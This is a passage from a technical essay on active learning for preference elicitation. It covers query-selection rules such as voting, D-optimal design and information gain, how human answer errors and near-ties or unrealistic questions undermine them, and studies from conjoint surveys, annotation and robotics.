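If the committee has one model for each of the robot's two hypotheses, questions A and B both split the vote and both score 0.25. The scores are equal because a model that gives "first" a probability of 0.52 casts the same vote as one that gives it 0.90. Houlsby and colleagues found that a committee of this kind did poorly on their noisy block of data for this reason.

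Voting tends to pick near-ties once the models have learned most of what there is to learn. The models then agree on the order of any pair with a large value gap, and their small remaining differences can reverse the order only where the gap is close to zero. Identical options are an exception because Shin and colleagues count a tie as a vote for the same side in every model, so the vote is unanimous and the score is zero.

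A designer can avoid much of the problem by comparing the models' probabilities instead of their votes. The variance of the probabilities is 0.0004 for A and 0.16 for B. Near an even split, information gain in bits is roughly 2.9 times this variance, so the two rules usually rank the same questions highest.

Shin and colleagues compared voting with information gain on five simulated control tasks, including two mazes, a running robot and a traffic problem. They scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where random actions score 0 and a system trained on the true values scores 100. With several models, voting did better on three tasks and information gain on two. In the larger maze, voting scored 86 and information gain 71, while in a kitchen task voting scored 105 and information gain 159. Each score is an average of only three runs.

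These results don't show that voting would work well with people. The simulated answerer always picked the option with the higher true value, however small the difference, so a near-tie was as easy to answer as any other question. Under those conditions a rule loses little by ignoring how confident each model is.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about poor estimates of uncertainty. Shin and colleagues also tried dropout, a method that needs less computation. It uses one network and randomly switches off parts of it to produce varied predictions. Information gain with dropout did worse than random questions on all five tasks. The formula was the same as before, but it relied on a poor estimate of what the learner did not know. Voting among several models beat random questions on four tasks. Shin and colleagues write that it did so on all five, but in their results random questions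 scored 110 on the traffic problem and voting scored 89.

### D-optimal design

D-optimal design comes from statistics and applies most naturally when an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. The learner keeps a best estimate of the weights and a region of other plausible weights around it. A covariance matrix records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are correlated, and its determinant measures the size of the region. A D-optimal rule uses this determinant to choose questions. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by information gain and uses the determinant only to decide when to stop.

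Under the logistic model, one answer divides the determinant by about 1 + p(1 − p)·v. The rule can therefore score a question by

p(1 − p) · v

p is the chance that the person answers "first" if the best estimate is right, and v is the variance of the learner's estimate of the value gap. v equals xᵀΣx, where x is the difference between the options' features and Σ is the covariance matrix.

This rule favors near-ties by design. Its first factor, the product of choice probabilities from Liu and colleagues' formula, is largest at a tie because the logistic curve is steepest there, so a small change in the weights changes the probabilities of the answers most. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues learn to classify single items instead of pairs, but in their formula for revising beliefs, an answer also counts most when the item is on the boundary between the classes, where they also expect people to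 be unsure.

The second factor screens out questions with similar options, because halving every difference between the options' features cuts v to a quarter. The highest scores go to questions that pose large trade-offs between features the learner is still unsure about.

Information gain behaves differently at first and similarly later. When v is small, information gain under the logistic model is approximately

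p(1 − p) · v / (2 ln 2)

so it ranks questions in the same order as the D-optimal rule. Suppose the learner knows the value gaps of two pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it estimates the first gap at 0 and the second at 4, information gain is about 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.0005 for the second. Late in learning, then, information gain favours near-ties too, provided that the options differ enough for v to be worth reducing. Question A scored so badly because its two hypotheses put the value gap at +0.08 and −0.08, so there was hardly anything to find out.

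### Simulated users and real ones

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on 100 simulated users, each represented by a randomly drawn set of weights. The four tasks were an abstract system of equations, a car on a road, a robot tossing an object into a basket, and a single-armed Fetch robot reaching past an obstacle. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. Information gain learned faster in all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones.

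However, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. This suggests that it led to fewer than volume removal mainly because volume removal asked unusually hard questions. The simulated users also answered according to the same logistic model that the robot assumed, so the simulations did not test what happens when that assumption fails.

In the study with people, 15 participants took part in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 watched a real Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each rule, mixed in random order, without knowing which rule produced which question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

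Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided such pairs. The difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks but not with the Fetch robot. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants saw the best movement according to the weights learned under each rule, and they preferred the one from information gain. This comparison was not made with the Fetch robot because computing the movements would have taken too long.

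This is good evidence that people find questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal. It does not establish that they answered more accurately, because nobody knows a participant's true weights and the study did not repeat questions to check whether the answers were consistent. The final preferences also do not show that ease caused the better result. The robot learns almost nothing from a comparison of two nearly identical movements, even if the person answers perfectly, so volume removal would have done worse anyway.

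The study also had no third condition with random questions. It ended after 15 questions per rule, when many uncertainties were probably still large enough for the robot to find clear contrasts. Before the questions began, participants ranked the relevant features by importance, which was meant to make their answers consistent. This ranking may have made trade-offs easier than they would be for someone who had not just thought about their priorities. The 2020 paper reports the same study, so it adds no independent confirmation.

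### What a wider pair can and cannot do

The difference between alike and balanced options explains why information gain can solve one half of the problem. Suppose again that the value of a speed falls with the square of its distance from the person's ideal. A little algebra then gives the value gap between any two speeds:

value gap = 2 × (distance between the speeds) × (distance from their midpoint to the ideal)

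The pairs 4.9 and 5.1 m/s and 2 and 8 m/s both have their midpoint at 5, so both test whether a person's ideal lies above or below 5 m/s. If the ideal is 6 m/s, the gap is 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 for the first pair and 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 for the second. The logistic model predicts that this person picks the better speed 60% of the time from the first pair and practically always from the second.

If the robot considers every ideal speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely, uncertainty sampling and volume removal give the two pairs the same score, but information gain is 0.19 bits for the narrow pair and 0.96 bits for the wide one. The robot can therefore avoid similar options without losing information if the pool contains a wider pair with the same midpoint. However, the squared formula favours ever wider pairs, which pushes the learner towards extreme options.

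For a person whose ideal is 5.01 m/s, 2 m/s is 3.01 too slow and 8 m/s is 2.99 too fast. The gap is 0.12, so the model predicts that they will choose the better speed only 53% of the time. Offering 0 and 10 m/s instead would raise this only to 55%, because those speeds, though further apart, are also almost equally far from the ideal.

At the beginning such people are rare, because the wide pair has a gap below 2 only for ideals within about 0.17 m/s of the midpoint, which is 3% of the range. But if the robot has already narrowed the ideal to between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, everyone it still considers possible is close to the midpoint, so the gap can't exceed 1.2 and the wide pair provides 0.08 bits of information.

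The robot could make the question easy again by moving the midpoint between the two speeds away from 5 m/s. Given a choice between 3 and 9 m/s, anyone with an ideal near 5 clearly prefers 3. But the robot can already predict that answer, so it would learn nothing by asking. To find out which side of 5 the ideal is on, it needs a question whose better option changes at 5, and a person whose ideal is exactly 5 would find those two options equally good. The robot could still ask at larger gaps and count the rare mistakes, but that method relies on the exact shape of the answer curve.

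So information gain doesn't guarantee that the questions will stay easy to the end. Whether this is a fault depends on how accurately the answer model predicts people's errors. Uncertainty sampling, volume removal and voting can waste questions on near-ties even when the model is right, because they ignore how reliable the answer would be under each hypothesis. Information gain accounts for the errors that the model predicts. If those predictions are correct and the rule still selects a near-tie, no other single question in the pool is expected to reveal more about the person's values, although the near-tie may be tiresome to answer.

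If people err more than the model predicts, the question's score is too high and the robot gives the answer too much weight. For example, if the true chances for question B were 0.60 and 0.40, the question would yield 0.03 bits of information instead of 0.53, and two in five answers would lead the robot to assign 90% probability to the wrong hypothesis.

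## Measuring where people answer badly

Information gain depends on an answer model, which includes how often people answer each question wrongly. Nobody has yet answered most of the questions in the pool, so the designer has to assume some pattern of error.

### Four shapes of error

The simplest assumption is that every answer is equally noisy. Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020) make this assumption in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, which describes a system that learns what somebody likes from ratings, with online advertisements as the main example. Their simulated user adds a random error to every rating, with a standard deviation of 6 on a scale that runs from about −28 to 28. They chose a large error to test the method in the extreme. But the errors favour neither high nor low ratings, and they are no larger for strange items than for familiar ones.

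For comparisons, the equivalent is a constant error rate. If that rate is 10%, every question that splits the learner's hypotheses evenly has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. The household robot would then have no reason to prefer a choice between 2 and 8 m/s to one between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

The logistic model predicts fewer errors as the value gap between options grows. Bıyık and colleagues defend it as the standard choice in their field and cite support from neuroscience and psychology. But it predicts the same error rate for all questions with the same gap, as it did with the phone plans.

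A third shape allows for other sources of difficulty by dividing the value gap by a difficulty factor, s:

P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap / s))

At s = 1 this is the ordinary logistic model. The designer can let s grow with the number of features on which the options conflict, or with the distance from anything the person knows. Survey researchers have similarly used measures of a question's complexity to adjust the size of the random error in their models, according to *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*.

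A designer can choose from several measures of how hard a question is to answer. *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods* (DeShazo and Fermo, 2002) uses five that describe the structure of a choice, in work on tourism to nature reserves in Guatemala and Costa Rica. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that a comparison gets easier as one option comes closer to beating the other on every feature. None of these measures covers unfamiliarity, so a designer would need a separate one for that.

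The fourth shape is systematic bias. People may lean towards the option listed first, the longer reply or the cheaper product, regardless of how much they value it. A designer can represent this by adding a fixed bonus to the favoured option's value.

Suppose the computer assistant from earlier asks its client about travel. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer to each of three questions under each assumption. The difficulty factor is 4 for the unfamiliar holidays and 1 for the flights. The bias gives the worse option a bonus of 1 because it is listed first.

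| Question | Value gap | Constant | Logistic | Logistic with difficulty | Logistic with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two very similar flights | 0.4 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| Two flights that differ only in price, by a lot | 4 | 10% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Two unfamiliar holidays that differ in many ways | 4 | 10% | 2% | 27% | 5% |

The logistic model gives the last two questions the same error rate, so a learner that relies on it won't avoid the question about the holidays. Like the habit of picking longer replies, the bias matters most when the options are nearly tied, because it then leads people to choose the worse flight more often than the better one.

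### How selection exploits a wrong answer model

Suppose two hypotheses about a person are equally likely and predict opposite answers to a question. If the person answers correctly 99% of the time, the answer carries 0.92 bits of information. If they answer correctly 60% of the time, it carries 0.03 bits. A learner that assumes 99% accuracy when the true rate is 60% overestimates the information in an answer by a factor of about thirty. After one answer, it also assigns 99% probability to one hypothesis when it should assign 60%.

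Such an answer can be worse than no answer. We can check this by scoring the learner by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gives to the truth. A correct answer raises that probability from 50% to 99%, a gain of 0.99 bits, while a wrong answer lowers it to 1%, a loss of 5.64 bits. If 60% of answers are correct, the learner loses 1.67 bits on average. It breaks even only when 85% are correct.

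Overestimating how often people err does much less harm than underestimating it. If a learner assumes that 60% of answers are correct when 99% are, it still gains 0.26 bits on average, although it could have gained 0.92. So a designer who is unsure how often people err should assume too many errors rather than too few.

Choosing questions by information gain favors those where the model overestimates people's accuracy, which is the more harmful mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each of which settles a separate yes-or-no point about the person. People answer 990 of them correctly 80% of the time, as the model predicts. For the other ten, the model predicts 99%, but people answer correctly only 60% of the time. Ten questions drawn at random would include one of these about one time in ten, but a system that ranks questions by information gain asks all ten first. It then holds ten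 conclusions, each with 99% confidence, and on average four of them are wrong.

This can happen even if the model is not too optimistic overall. Suppose that all 1,000 questions really have a value gap of 2, so that people answer 88% of them correctly, and that the learner estimates each gap with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Half of the estimates will be too low, but the highest will be about 5.2. At that gap the model predicts 99.5% correct answers, and the rule selects questions with estimates like this one. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) describes an effect of this kind in consumer surveys and calls it the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the object was worth.

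A model can also be wrong because it is too simple to represent what the person wants, as a weighted sum of a few features often is. Sollich and Saad (1994) analysed a learner that could not reproduce the rule it was trying to learn. When it chose the questions that revealed most about the true rule, its predictions ended up worse than those of a learner given random examples. Sollich and Saad attribute this to a lack of feedback, because this way of choosing questions ignored how well the learner was doing.

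### Balanced options in consumer surveys

Market researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In a conjoint study or choice experiment, they ask people to compare invented products, then use a statistical model to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. Respondents cost money, so researchers look for statistically efficient designs, which are sets of questions that let them estimate the weights precisely from few answers.

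Designers traditionally built these sets as if people gave no weight to any feature. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, showed that designers could do better by roughly guessing the weights in advance and using the guesses to offer options of nearly equal value. In five designs, balancing the options reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The reduction was smaller, but still substantial, when the guesses were badly wrong.

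That test covers wrong guesses about what people value, but not wrong guesses about how well they answer, and even small errors of the second kind can cancel the savings. If balanced questions halve the number of respondents needed, each answer has to provide twice the precision. But if people answer these questions less consistently, responding to every value gap as if it were some percentage smaller, precision falls roughly with the square of the fraction that remains. A reduction of 29% would cancel the largest saving, and a reduction of only 5% would cancel the smallest.

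People do seem to answer less consistently when the questions are more informative. *Designing discrete choice experiments* (2008) reports 44 experiments on two kinds of product, which varied the number of features and how far the options differed on them. Respondents answered less consistently as the statistical efficiency of the questions increased, whatever the number of features. The result held after the analysis allowed for differences in taste between people. A logistic model would predict some loss of consistency if the more efficient questions were also closer to ties, so the finding alone doesn't show how far that model is wrong. But it is evidence against assuming that the efficiency of the questions has no effect on the answers.

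Others have expected hard questions to produce better answers. Hauser and Toubia collect several versions of this idea, including that people may find difficult pairs more interesting, and that they may take longer over balanced options and so make fewer mistakes. To test the idea, they looked at adaptive conjoint analysis, a popular commercial method that uses each person's earlier answers to pick pairs of products as close as possible to a tie. It asks people to rate how strongly they prefer one product to the other.

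The products were laptop bags with nine optional features and two possible prices. The method chose the pairs for 80 randomly assigned people, while another 88 answered a fixed set. The estimated errors were 16% larger for the pairs the method chose, a statistically significant difference. The number of answers needed to average out errors grows with the square of their size, so errors 16% larger would take about a third more answers. The study covered only one product and fairly few people, and the estimate depends on a statistical model of the ratings. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that close questions make people more careful.

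The two groups' answers also led to different estimates of what people would pay for a handle, averaging about $28 with the chosen pairs and about $16 with the fixed set. A company that had to charge $20 for a handle would add it based on the first estimate and leave it out based on the second.

Hauser and Toubia trace part of such differences to the winner's curse. For example, suppose a pocket is worth 30 points to somebody and a handle is worth 20.

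1. The first question compares a bag that has only the pocket with one that has only the handle. A perfect answer would be 10 points in favour of the pocket, but the person's error is equally likely to be +15 or −15, so the answer is either 25 or −5.
2. The next question measures whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that gives the closest pair. To keep things simple, assume that this second answer is accurate.
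3. After an answer of 25, the method measures the handle at 20 and concludes that the pocket is worth 45. After −5, it measures the pocket at 30 and concludes that the handle is worth 35.

On average, the method values the pocket at 37.5 and the handle at 27.5. Both figures are 7.5 too high, so the error is proportionally larger for the handle, the less valuable feature. In a simulation of the real method, the bias disappeared when Hauser and Toubia kept the chosen questions but generated new errors for the answers. This is good evidence that the bias came from letting errors in earlier answers determine later questions.

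Hauser and Toubia's result applies to ratings. In simulations of a different adaptive method, in which people only chose the better product, they found no such bias. Near-ties also make ratings less informative. If every pair is perfectly balanced, every accurate rating is zero, and a person who cared about none of the features would give the same ratings. In a simulation, Hauser and Toubia found an efficiency loss of 26.5%.

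*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* replies that a learner can ignore the problem if it uses Bayes' rule. Such a learner picks each question using answers it already has, so the choice adds no evidence about the person and needs no correction. This argument works if the learner's assumptions are right, but Bayes' rule takes the answer model as given. If the model gives an answer a 99% probability when the true probability is 60%, the learner will be overconfident, and it will still select the questions where this happens.

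Efficient questions can also change how people decide. In a survey about care at the end of life, 525 people answered two sets of choices between care plans. The eight choices in the first set were as efficient as possible, with every feature at its best or worst level. Sixty per cent of respondents answered all eight by looking at a single feature, and most of these chose the cheapest plan. The four choices in the second set were less efficient and required less weighing of features against each other. A third of the people who had relied on one feature, or 20% of the whole sample, now weighed several features at least once.

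Some of those changes may have been slips, and the people who kept to one feature may really have cared about nothing else. The others seem to have followed their rule because the first set was difficult. This kind of error is especially hard to notice because someone who always picks the cheapest plan is consistent, so a learner would take their answers as reliable evidence that they care only about cost.

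### Sentences that models find hard

The questions in these surveys had no right answers, but an expert can check annotations of text. In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) studied a system that learned to recognise names, such as those of telescopes, celestial objects and spectral features, in summaries of astronomy papers. Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked the names by hand.

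To find out whether informative sentences were harder, the researchers took 1,000 randomly drawn sentences that both students had marked. They ranked these by how much two models disagreed about them, which is how the system would have chosen sentences to ask about. The students agreed less often on the sentences the models disagreed about most. The same sentences were apparently difficult for both the models and the students, mostly because it was hard to tell where a name begins and ends.

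Students agreed only slightly less on sentences where the models disagreed more. Among sentences in which at least one student had marked a name, the correlation was between −0.04 and −0.10, depending on how the researchers measured the models' disagreement. Students also tended to spend longer per word on these sentences. That correlation was 0.22 for the measure used in the live experiment, but almost zero for one of the others.

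In the live experiment, active learning still helped. The system needed about 24,000 words of chosen sentences to reach the accuracy it reached with 39,000 words of random ones, a saving of 38.5%. But the students' time is what costs money, and the saving would disappear if they spent over 60% longer per word on the chosen sentences. The average times Hachey and colleagues report for the 1,000 sentences differ by less than this, though the live system chose from a larger pool and could find harder sentences.

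Harder questions can be worth asking if the answers get only a little worse. The students scored 85.5 out of 100 for agreement across all 1,000 sentences, each of which had a correct answer. Near-ties between preferences are a harsher test because the error rate can approach 50% and no expert can say which answer was right.

### Agreement about chatbot replies

People who compare chatbot replies usually disagree quite often, and designers may be tempted to judge the quality of their data by an average rate of agreement. For active learning, the average hides what matters. If two people share the same values and each picks the better reply with probability p, independently of the other, the chance that they agree is

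agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose the average agreement is 70%. People might pick the better reply 82% of the time in every pair, or they might always pick it in two pairs out of five and choose at random in the other three. A learner that draws pairs at random gets the same average agreement in both cases. But in the second case, a learner that looks for close pairs may ask only about the pairs where people choose at random.

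A designer therefore needs to know how often people agree at each level of difference in quality. The designer has to measure quality without using the votes, for instance through longer assessments by a separate group of judges. If the designer calls replies "close in quality" because the votes were split, agreement on close pairs will be low by definition.

Disagreement between people can come from differences in taste as well as from mistakes. One person may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and each may choose consistently. For a system that learns one person's preferences, the useful measure is how often that person gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

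### Estimating the error curve

Repeating questions measures this directly. The person answers a question, deals with others for a while, and then sees the first question again with the two options in swapped positions. If both answers have the same independent chance of being right, the agreement formula applies:

| Correct answers | Agreement between first and second answer |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
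| 90% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |

Repeating questions quickly shows when a model overestimates how accurately people answer them. If the model's predicted accuracy is 99% and the true accuracy is 60%, a designer who repeats 20 questions expects about 20 matching pairs of answers and finds about 10. Repeats are much worse at separating poor answers from guesses, because answers that are 60% accurate agree 52% of the time and guesses agree 50% of the time. Detecting that difference takes roughly 2,500 repeats.

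Repeating a question also misses some errors. A person who remembers their first answer may give it again, which makes the answers look more reliable than they are. Someone who always picks the cheapest plan will give the same answer every time. Swapping the positions of the options does reveal people who favour one side, because their second answer tends to contradict the first, and agreement can fall below 50%.

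Questions with known answers fill some of these gaps. The assistant could offer two flights that differ only in price. A client who picks the more expensive one has probably misread the question or clicked carelessly. About 100 such questions are enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from random guessing. But these questions are among the easiest because one option is at least as good in every respect, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the client handles trade-offs.

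For harder questions, the designer can tell people what to value. With the phone plans discussed earlier, the instructions can fix monthly use at 7 gigabytes and ask for the cheapest plan, so there is a correct answer even when the comparison is awkward. This measures how well people make a trade-off when they know its terms. The error rate may be higher for real preferences, because people may also not know what they want, which this method can't measure.

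The designer should choose these test questions separately from the selection rule, so that they cover the full range of predicted value gaps and of novelty. Novelty could be the distance from a question's options to the nearest option the person has used or judged before. A second group, made up of the questions the rule currently ranks highest, would also be useful because those questions come next. The predicted gaps should come from a model trained on other answers. Otherwise an accidental answer will raise the predicted gap and then seem to confirm it.

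Few people will answer hundreds of test questions, so the designer usually has to combine results from many people and assume that their errors follow the same curve even if their values differ. Everyone should then get the same questions. Louviere and colleagues warn that people may seem to differ in how much they care about price only because some saw more high prices than others. Adaptive questions add another problem because each person's values affect which questions they get. In one of Hauser and Toubia's simulations, combining adaptive ratings from people with different tastes made the average weights 41% too low.

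The last step is to plot agreement against the predicted gap, with separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Under the logistic model, agreement should be 52% at a gap of 0.4, 79% at a gap of 2 and 96% at a gap of 4. Suppose that at a predicted gap of 4, people repeat their answer to 48 of 50 familiar questions, which fits the model, but to only 34 of 50 unfamiliar ones. That 68% agreement corresponds to 80% correct answers instead of the 98% that the model predicts. Each unfamiliar question is then worth about 0.28 bits, compared with the 0.87 bits the learner has assumed.

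With only 50 repeats, the true figure for the unfamiliar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 89%. Because overrating a question does more damage than underrating it, a cautious designer would use a figure near the lower end until more answers come in.

Agreement may fall below the logistic curve because people make more mistakes than the model predicts or because the learner overestimated the value gaps. The measured curve is useful in either case, since the selection rule uses only how often people answer correctly at a given predicted gap. To improve the model, the designer has to know which reason applies. It helps to ask people how difficult they found each question, as *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* did. If people call a question easy and still contradict themselves, a confusing layout or a careless click is a more likely cause than a difficult trade-off.

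A curve fitted to these results can replace the designer's original guess, but only within the range the test covered. If the strangest holiday in the test was a week in a neighbouring country, the results don't measure the error rate for a year at sea.

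## Limiting which questions may be asked

A designer who has measured people's errors only on ordinary holidays can exclude questions about unusual trips, such as a year at sea. How often such questions come up depends on where the candidate questions come from. The designer can take them from real cases, such as trips that people have booked, or generate them by combining features freely. Combining features freely allows every question the features can describe, including many that nobody can answer.

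### A blur between two digits

Kevin Lang and Eric Baum ran into this problem in 1992, when they tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by asking people about images. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes their method, which starts from two examples with different labels, say a 5 and a 7, and asks about the point halfway between them. This is a blend in which every pixel has the average brightness of the two originals. If the person calls the blend a 5, the boundary between the labels must lie between the blend and the 7, so the next image is one quarter 5 and three quarters 7. After six answers, the learner has located the boundary to within 1/64 of the distance between the two digits.

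The network's boundaries are made of flat pieces. To determine one piece, the learner needs as many boundary points as the image has pixels. For a small image of 64 pixels, with six answers for each point, that means at least 384 questions, most of them about blends close to the boundary.

In the original experiments, a computer answered these questions perfectly. In one test, the learner had to reproduce random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units (each of which supplies one flat piece), and it found at least 197 of the hidden units in each of five trials. Another test used parity, the rule that says whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The midpoint between two different strings contains halves, and parity is not defined for halves. Baum and Lang chose a formula that extends the rule to fractions, but people have no such formula for a blend of two digits.

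Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the digit learner typically showed people a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that their answers were very inconsistent. They add that psychologists find the same inconsistency whenever people have to say exactly where a concept ends. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) gives a different explanation, that many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only artificial hybrids without natural meaning.

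Both explanations fit, because the blurred image is both a near-tie and an exotic question. But they call for different remedies. Drawing images from real envelopes would remove the hybrids, but near-ties could remain, because a hurried 7 may still look half like a 5.

Settles describes two ways of drawing questions from real cases, which researchers proposed in response to such problems. In one, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to ask about each. In the other, the learner ranks a large collection and asks about the best. He also gives an example where inventing questions works well. A "robot scientist" designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant with a mixture of nutrients. Even a strange mixture gives a usable answer, because the yeast either grows or doesn't. Choosing the cheapest available experiments would have cost three times as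 much in materials, and choosing at random would have cost a hundred times as much.

The theoretical case for inventing questions is weaker than such successes suggest. Freund, Seung and colleagues note that each known proof that it helps covers one particular kind of rule. They also cite a proof that it cannot reduce the number of examples needed in a standard model of learning, where the learner must predict well whatever the mix of cases. Real examples show the learner which cases are common, and it cannot find that out from cases it made up.

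### Tolerating bad answers near the boundary

Lang and Baum's failure led Angluin and colleagues to ask what a learner could still achieve if some answers were missing or wrong. In their first model, the person may answer "I don't know" to some questions, and in their second, the person may answer some wrongly. An imaginary opponent picks which questions get these answers so as to do the most harm. Repeating a question doesn't help, because it gets the same answer every time.

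When people can't classify an image, the paper mostly allows the learner's final rule to label it either way, on the grounds that the system's label doesn't matter in such cases. For several simple kinds of logical rule, the paper gives learning methods whose running time grows only moderately with the number and length of the badly answered questions. Wrong answers are at least as hard to handle as missing ones, and the paper includes an example in which they require vastly more questions.

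Two assumptions make these results difficult to use for preferences. The first is that, except for the simplest rules, the learner can present its complete rule and receive a correct reply, either "yes" or an example that the rule gets wrong. Nobody can check an assistant's entire model of their values this way. The second is that only a small number of questions are answered badly. But there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ black-and-white images of 64 pixels, so if only one in a billion were a confusing blur, there would still be 18 billion of them.

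*Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997) limits where errors can occur instead of how many there can be. It assumes that answers may be wrong only near the boundary, and that the cases a learner typically meets lie elsewhere. Suppose the computer assistant has only one threshold to find, the value its client places on an hour. The true value is $20, and any answer about prices between $18 and $22 may be wrong. The assistant searches by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Because all answers outside the $18 to $22 band are correct, the final estimate always lies within it. If no real offer falls in that band, the assistant decides every offer correctly.

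With more features, a small error in locating the boundary can become a large one farther away. Suppose the boundary is a straight line and the learner finds two points on it, each of which may be off by 1 unit. If the points are 2 units apart and the errors go in opposite directions, the line tilts and is 19 units off at a distance of 20 units from the first point. If the points are 20 units apart, the line is never more than 1 unit off between them. Baum and Lang's learner looks for its further points close to the first one, which risks the larger error.

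Blum and colleagues extend one of Baum's methods to cope with such errors. They show that a learner can still find a rule made of two linear conditions, such as one requiring a flight to score well enough on each of two weighted sums of its features. They prove similar results for a few kinds of logical formula.

The guarantee suits a designer who only needs good decisions, since a mistake about a $19 offer costs the client $1, but it doesn't help one who needs the exact value. It also assumes that people answer reliably away from the boundary, which may not hold for a question about a year at sea, even if that question is far from the boundary.

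### The pull towards extremes

The logistic model makes a stronger version of the same assumption, because it predicts that people answer best when the value gap is widest. A short calculation shows how a learner uses that prediction.

Suppose one feature has a weight that is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, and two options differ by x units on that feature alone, so the value gap is 0.5x. The learner can't tell which option is better, so the information gain is one bit minus the person's unpredictability, as it was for the robot's slow and fast movements. As x grows, the logistic model predicts fewer errors, so the information gain keeps rising.

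| Difference x | Value gap | Predicted correct answers | Predicted information (bits) | Information if strange options cause errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 16 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The last column divides the value gap by a difficulty factor of 1 + (x/8)². This formula is invented, but it represents a plausible pattern: people get more confused as the options get further apart. With this factor, the best question has a difference of 8. A learner that uses the plain logistic model instead picks the largest difference the designer allows, such as 16 or 32, because it always asks the highest-scoring question, even when the predicted improvement is tiny.

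Increasing the difference from 8 to 16 is predicted to add another 0.13 bits, but under the invented pattern it loses about that much. It also makes the learner overconfident, because at a difference of 16 people would choose correctly 83% of the time instead of the predicted 99.97%.

The same tendency moved the household robot from asking people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s towards asking them to choose between standing still and sprinting. By avoiding similar options, the robot moves towards unusual ones. When the options have several features, the learner tends to set them all to extreme values at once, as in the most efficient choices in the end-of-life survey.

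A learner chooses extreme questions mainly when it is still finding out what people like and dislike, which is also when it knows least about how they answer. If it already knows that the weight is positive and only has to find out whether it is 0.5 or 1, a very wide pair gets the same answer under both hypotheses. Information gain then peaks at only 0.03 bits, at a difference of about 3.

### Real cases that teach nothing

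If the learner draws its questions from real cases, the pool can contain blends of digits or sprinting robots only if someone has recorded them. The pool can still contain bad questions, though, and a selection rule may favor them.

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested active learning on systems that answer questions about photographs. They tried eight methods, including uncertainty sampling and a version of information gain, with five models on four collections, the largest with over 900,000 examples. The correct answers were already on file, so nobody had to answer questions during the experiment. Active learning did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse, apart from a slight advantage for one method with one model on a small collection.

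To find out why, the researchers trained a model on a whole collection and recorded how much confidence it placed in each correct answer during training. Confidence started low and stayed low for 25–30% of the examples. They inspected 100 of these from two of the collections and found that all belonged to recognisable groups. Some required the model to read text in the picture, such as a word on a car, and others required outside knowledge. In the second collection, some were ambiguous, such as a question about what is on a shelf that holds several things.

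The selection rules chose these examples early because the model's predictions for them were always uncertain, even after training on the answers. Each batch was a tenth of the pool, so a rule that always preferred such examples could fill its first two or three batches with them. Random choice selected them only in proportion to their number.

When the researchers removed half of the pool, starting with the examples that scored lowest on a combination of confidence and variability, active learning needed only a third to a half as many examples as random choice. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped least. This is strong evidence that something in the removed half was hurting active learning. It is weaker evidence that the unlearnable groups in particular were responsible, because they made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two fifths of the removed examples came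 from outside those groups.

A designer can't copy this directly either, since the researchers needed every answer in the pool to decide what to remove. They present it as a diagnosis and suggest redrawing the map after each batch, using the answers collected so far.

Most of these questions were hard for the models but easy for people, who can read a word on a car. The equivalent in preference learning would be a person who consistently prefers one reply because of a joke that the reward model can't represent. Answers about such pairs are reliable, but the model can't use them. The ambiguous questions are closer to the problem of people answering badly, because a person who sees several things on the shelf has to guess which one the question means.

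### Invented questions that look real

A designer can also let the learner invent questions but penalise it for unrealistic ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version ReQueST. The system first learns from recorded behaviour what is likely to happen in its environment. It then composes imaginary behaviour, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels. For each imagined sequence it maximises

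usefulness + λ · log(likelihood)

where the likelihood says how realistic the sequence is, and λ sets how much realism counts. ReQueST uses four measures of usefulness in turn: disagreement among several reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and difference from earlier questions.

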